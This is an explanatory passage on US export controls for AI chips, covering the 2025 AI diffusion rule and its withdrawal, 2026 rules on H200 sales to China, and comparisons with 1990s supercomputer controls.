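In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration used this measure in a worldwide licensing system called the AI diffusion rule. The United States and 18 close allies faced few restrictions. Most other countries could each import chips with a combined rating of 790 million from 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. Larger amounts were allowed for companies that met security conditions. Countries under American arms embargoes, including China, remained largely cut off. The rule also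 required licences to export the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some advanced models.

Supporters of the AI Diffusion Rule wanted to keep the largest clusters in trusted countries and stop China from obtaining chips through other countries. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. It said the rule was bureaucratic and would damage relations with countries in the middle tier. Nvidia had also opposed the rule. The country tiers resembled those in the 1996 export controls, but the new rule limited the number of chips a country could accumulate as well as the speed of each product. The limit on quantity addressed the old problem of buyers joining permitted machines together, but required much more paperwork.

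In January 2026, the US Commerce Department partly loosened its controls on chip exports to China. It had normally refused licences for advanced AI chips, but it began to consider applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, which has the H100's processing performance but faster memory, meets both conditions, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a memory speed of about 4,800 gigabytes per second. The early Blackwell chips exceed both limits. An exporter also had to have the chips tested in the United States, show that the sale would not cause shortages there, and sell China no more than half as many as it sold to American customers.

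*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues against selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China. It estimates that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Counting each H200 as one H100-equivalent, that is about a fifth of the 15 million H100-equivalents that Epoch estimated for the whole world. The three million figure is an assumption rather than a forecast, and either the American or the Chinese government could block the sales. Supporters reply that the sales pay for American research and keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia's software.

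Evidence from China suggests the shortage is real. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that uses domestic chips has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2. One site can't show China's total computing power, but a gap of that size is consistent with limits on chip manufacturing.

A Chinese company can also rent chips abroad without importing any. The Commerce Department's interim rule of November 2026, which tightened checks on chip factories, also targets this remote access to GPUs. According to the legal publication Lawfare, the department had already used export rules in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced AI models until 1 July.

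### Are supercomputer controls a good guide?

The 1998 Stanford study of export controls set as one condition that the computers have features that make control possible. AI clusters meet this condition better than the machines of the 1990s did. Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips and TSMC makes them. A leading cluster needs hundreds of thousands of chips, too many to smuggle in luggage. Colossus 2 has a capacity of 946 megawatts. Epoch has used satellite images and building permits to map sites that hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power.

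Supercomputer controls taught officials to count the performance of a whole system as well as that of each machine, as the 2022 rule on Chinese supercomputers does. Licence applications identify buyers, but the Silicon Graphics sale showed that this helps only if someone checks the names.

Fixed limits on computing performance may soon become outdated. Between 1996 and 2002, the American export licensing limit for countries such as China and Russia rose 27-fold as ordinary computers improved. If the record performance of a single AI site keeps doubling every seven months, it will rise by the same factor in less than three years. Colossus 2 can already perform about 2.2 × 10^21 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, 22 times the reporting limit of 2023. A reporting limit can stay low without doing much harm because it only produces more reports, but a fixed licensing limit soon blocks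 ordinary trade.

Access to AI also depends less on access to one large machine. Developers can divide a training run among several sites, and better methods let them train an equally capable model with less computing. Once a model is trained, anyone with the weights can run copies on far fewer chips. A weapons code was much harder to use without test data and experienced designers, so a new nuclear power faced other obstacles besides restrictions on computers. If a developer publishes an AI model's weights, chip controls can limit how many copies a rival runs, but they can't keep the rival from obtaining the model.

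Export controls also put more sales at risk than they once did. Computer exports to China that needed a licence were worth tens of millions of dollars a year in 2004, while the AI chip market is now worth hundreds of billions. Larger possible losses give companies more reason to lobby against controls and China more reason to replace American chips. High demand for the chips also gives the United States more influence over buyers.

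Export controls were never designed to address risks from computers at home. During the Cold War, the American government owned or paid for most of the country's fastest computers and knew what they were used for. Companies now own the largest clusters, most of which are in the United States, where a company needs no export licence to train a model for its own use. The 2023 reporting duty was a direct attempt to address this gap, and the older controls are little help in deciding what should replace it.
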